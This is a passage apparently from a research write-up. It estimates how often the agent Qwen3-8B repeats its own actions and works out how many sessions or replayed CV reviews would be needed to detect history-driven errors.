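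The correlation could well be higher than 0.1. When the harness summarised Qwen3-8B's history, 24.8% of the model's actions were exact repeats, yet about 43% of runs contained no repeats. If each action had an independent 24.8% chance of being a repeat, less than 2% of runs of average length (15 steps) would contain none.

A large operator could easily collect 727 sessions, but the assumed 2% may be too high. If only one CV in 200 breaks the pattern, the agent can wrongly continue it in at most 0.5% of reviews. If it wrongly rejects 40% of these exceptions after a repetitive history and 30% after a varied one, the error rates across all reviews are 0.2% and 0.15%. Detecting this difference would require about 110,000 independent reviews in each group.

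A replay can use only the exceptions, for which the same formula gives about 350 sessions per group. It can also put the same session in both groups, so that differences between tasks don't affect the comparison. Those differences may be large, because in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* the task explained far more of the variance than the model or the harness. Multiplying the replay's result by the share of exceptions in the operator's own traffic would then give a production rate.
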